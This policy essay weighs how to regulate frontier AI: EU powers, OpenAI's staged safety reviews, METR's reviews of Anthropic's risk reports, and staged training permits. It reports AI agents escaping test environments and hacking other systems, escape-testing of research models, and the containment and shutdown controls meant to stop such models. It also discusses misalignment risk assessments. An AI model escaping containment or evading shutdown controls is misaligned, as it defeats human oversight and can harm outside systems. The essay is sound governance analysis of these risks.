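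A license that applied only to sales would not have covered either incident. California's staged permits for driverless cars are a better precedent. An AI regulator could similarly issue separate permits for training a frontier model, using it inside the company and releasing it.

Regulators would have to decide on a training permit before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Reviewers could at least examine how well the company would contain the model, which is easier to test than the model's goals. They could have experts try to reach the internet from the training computers, check who can stop a training run, and time how long stopping it takes.

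### What exists in late 2026

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). AI Now has argued that rich technology companies often treat fines as a budget item, so the power to restrict market access may matter more.

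The Commission doesn't approve models before release, so the EU treats AI developers roughly as the United States treats carmakers, even though the EU requires approval for cars. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the EU's powers begin too late to cover some of the incidents that most need investigating.

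OpenAI's own process starts earlier, while a model is still in research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI has teams of its models try to escape from their isolated environments. Its control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, which shows that the reviews can have commercial consequences.

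OpenAI wants each frontier training run to have a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026) describes a further proposal, under which all developers would have to show adequate safeguards at agreed capability thresholds. The proposal doesn't specify the exact thresholds or how developers would pass them, so a regulator would have no acceptance criteria to enforce.

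Anthropic has let METR review its safety arguments. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier report in which Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

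In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

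METR had much better access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether the redactions affected its findings.

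春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic also began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. Amodei has compared such embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

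Gyges is right that access without any power to order changes is a weak safeguard. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records and can order changes, yet even they failed to get Silicon Valley Bank to fix its interest-rate model in time. But outsiders can learn more about the weak points in Anthropic's evidence from METR's published reviews than they can about a bank's models from a confidential examination.

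| | European Commission | OpenAI's own reviews | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed before release | No | Yes, from the company itself | No |
| Can stop a release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covers testing inside the company | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Independent of the developer | Yes | No, though outsiders test some models | Partly |

The FDA can hold a product back until the evidence is good enough, but none of these arrangements gives an independent authority that power. METR could only publish its criticism, and in May it supplied the missing evidence itself.

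### Approving models or regulating their uses

Each sector's regulator could judge the products built on a model instead of the model itself. A medical regulator knows what a correct diagnosis looks like and can weigh missed cases against unnecessary referrals. It can also accept a model for drafting letters but refuse it for prescribing drugs. AI Now favors applying FDA-style review to products rather than models, provided that developers have to document the underlying models.

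Sector rules leave gaps. The FDA mostly doesn't regulate general chatbots that people use for therapy, and the US guidance on banks' models excludes generative AI. No medical, banking or vehicle regulator is responsible for a model that escapes from a laboratory or helps someone build a weapon. Sector regulators could also duplicate work, with ten of them assigning their few specialists to examine the same model, each without seeing its training data.

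Those dangers are the best argument for regulating models directly. This is practical because few companies are involved: Reuters named only three US companies with the most advanced models. An agency could put a dozen specialists in each of them for less than many regulators spend on routine work. The main drawback is that a single delay would hold up every use of the model, including those that save lives, and a mistaken approval would affect just as many uses.

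Model-level review should be narrow. Sector regulators should decide whether a product is good enough for its job, while one technical agency checks frontier models for a short list of severe harms, starting before training. At first, that agency should issue staged permits and be able to halt a training run, but it should not certify any model as safe, because nobody has the evidence for that yet. It should also run some of the tests itself and publish what it can of the results. If developers write the tests, run them and decide what to disclose, a permit would add little to the reviews they already do.
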